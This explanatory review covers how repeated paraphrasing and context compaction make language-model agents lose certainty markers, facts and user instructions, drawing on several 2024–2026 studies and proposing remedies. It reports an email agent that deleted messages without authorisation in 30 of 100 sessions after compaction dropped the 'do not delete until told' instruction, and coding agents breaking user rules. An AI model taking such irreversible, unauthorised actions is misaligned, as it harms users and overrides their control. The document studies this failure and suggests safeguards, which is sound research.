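Repeated rewriting can change a text even if the model doesn't have to shorten it. Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for five rounds. They compared the certainty of each version with that of the original, using the same measure as in their other tests.

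For scientific findings, most shifts in certainty came in the first round, and later rounds added little. For X-ray sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, rising with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed about the same with every model, so later errors did not cancel earlier ones.

If each round had made a random 20% of the remaining sentences more certain, the total after five rounds would have been 67%. The actual total was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much less likely to change than others, perhaps because they contain no hedge. The X-ray sentences contained more hedging, with 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of text,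 but did not test it.

Longer chains can also change the facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item said that a lorry driver had been fined after his load fell and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it through Thai. By the tenth round, the car's £50,000 value had become a $50,000 fine given to a bus. By the hundredth, it had become $50,000 in compensation given to a small car.

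Texts lost facts fastest when they were translated repeatedly through Thai, and only slowly through French. The models also lost facts when they just rephrased English texts. With French, a temperature close to 0 limited the loss to a small drop in the first two rounds, after which the text was stable. Stricter instructions also helped. The models have seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest ones, and few real documents are rewritten 100 times. The study is therefore better evidence of how errors build up than of how many to expect.

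Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that chains of rewriting drift towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, which they call attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. An attractor would explain why some changes level off, since rewriting a text that already has the model's usual tone would barely change that tone. It would also mean that very different sources could end up sounding alike.

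### What agents lose and what they can look up

Lost detail does little harm if an agent can find it again. In *RECON* (2025), a system that condenses search results before an agent reads them, 14 of 100 condensed texts had lost the name, date, number or phrase that the question asked for. The agent often recovered by rewording its search.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues found the same in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) on much longer tasks, in which agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small models. Raising the length at which compaction started from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut GPT-5.4's average number of compactions per run from about 15 to two, but its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. Both models can take in about a million tokens. The agents kept their work in files, so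 they could reread most of what the summaries left out.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller limit, was less robust. On the research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. On the programs, the timing made no clear difference. The tests covered only three papers and two programs, so they could have missed a moderate effect on the other models.

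The summaries lost the task rules much more often than the scores. In the program task, the opening message told the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write its own implementation. These rules were not in any file. On average, the first summary omitted 31% of them, the tenth 64% and the thirtieth 88%, although the agent was instructed to keep constraints in its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 17% of the rules per summary, GPT-5.4 59% and GPT-5.3-Codex 91%.

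Part of the increase from 31% to 88% may come from those differences between models rather than from a steady loss within each run. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and Claude much less, so the GPT models probably account for most of the later summaries.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them overall, but the type of instruction made a large difference:

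| Type of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

A likely reason is that a summary written to help the agent continue will favour the goal and the next step. If the summary omits that the agent should pause for review, the agent can still continue, but not in the way the user wanted. With a second model as judge, the overall omission rate was higher, at 24.5%, but the contrast between what to build and the other two types was the same.

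### The August 2026 study of dropped instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such instructions *side constraints* because removing one leaves the main task unchanged. They inserted 15 side constraints, one at a time, into records of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compacted versions kept only 17% of the constraints.

This average is low partly because it includes two methods that don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less informative words, and both lost almost every instruction. Wang and colleagues also made many of the records by joining separate conversations on similar topics, so a summarizer might have treated an instruction from the first conversation as applying only to that one. But in a separate test on coding records whose instructions were there from the start, no method kept more than 28.6%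 of the instructions. Most of the summarizing models were small or open-weight, which may explain some of the gap between these results and the 81% in the real sessions that Salle and colleagues examined.

In records of tool-using agents, the better summarisation methods kept around 90% of the instructions when the records were 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell considerably as the records grew. Instructions near the end usually survived more often than those at the beginning. Calling an instruction important, or saying that it applied to the rest of the session, helped somewhat but was far from reliable.

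### Do the agents then break the rules?

The clearest evidence of harm is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues asked an agent running GPT-OSS 120B to suggest emails for deletion, but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message to continue that did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

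The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. Across all 100 sessions, deletions followed 37% of the summaries without the instruction (28 of 75) and 8% of those with it (2 of 25). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they aren't 100 independent trials, but the gap is large. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which suggests that losing the instruction was a major cause but not the only one.

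Salle and colleagues could not show the same effect in coding tasks. In the program task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. Of the instructions that became relevant again in the real sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped ones and 19% of the kept ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule had also done so before any compaction, so a faulty summary can't be the explanation there.

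### Returning to the original

The most direct remedy is to write every summary from the original text. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a November study of six models, agents worked something out and left notes for their successors, and the researchers checked each statement in the notes for accuracy. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and it disappeared when agents wrote each note from the full record. This is stronger evidence than Zahn and Chana's constraint test because the researchers changed the source of the summary and the loss went away.

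The cost calculation by Tirmazi and colleagues shows why agents don't go back to the original text at every step. Doing so is much more practical for a monthly report, because the writer can give the model the technicians' original reports, or at least check the final text against them.

Keeping the original isn't enough, because an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has no reason to look for it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history in a file and told the agent where to find it, no model's scores improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on the research papers.

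An alternative that takes less work is to leave old summaries unchanged. *ConCise* (2026) describes a search system that writes a short conclusion after each round, adds it to a list and never rewrites it. Early facts are then summarised only once, though the list keeps growing. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system for writing reports from many documents, shows the risk of rewriting summaries. It lists claims that its summaries have left out and puts them back, but the number of missing claims stayed high, partly because the check was strict and partly because the model rewrote each summary from scratch and could lose the restored claims again.

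### Storing exact details separately

Exact facts and standing instructions can also be kept outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the program then attached to the compacted text. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, models chose the answer that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Such a list also needs a way to remove instructions that the user later withdraws.

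For facts, Zahn and Chana propose a database in which each entry has a subject, a property and a value. It returned the right value every time in their main tests, but accuracy fell to 80% when they phrased questions in unusual ways, because the system looked under the wrong heading. Someone also has to decide what to store before knowing what people will ask.

Saving the exact words avoids some of that difficulty. *KV-LTM* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a running summary shortened the programming instruction "use type hints everywhere" to "use type hints", dropping the word that set its scope. Across 50 conversations, answers based on the summary matched the planted facts exactly in 14% of cases, against 89.5% for a searchable store of the original text and 93% for a method based on quotations. The same model, the old GPT-4o mini, answered in all three conditions, so the model alone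 doesn't explain the gap.

Someone running a long task can do the same by hand by keeping a short file of rules and exact figures that the agent must read after every compaction and may not rewrite. For actions that can't be undone, a technical block is safer still. For example, a mail program can require the user's approval for each deletion, regardless of what the summary kept. The email agent sometimes deleted messages even after the user's instruction had been repeated.
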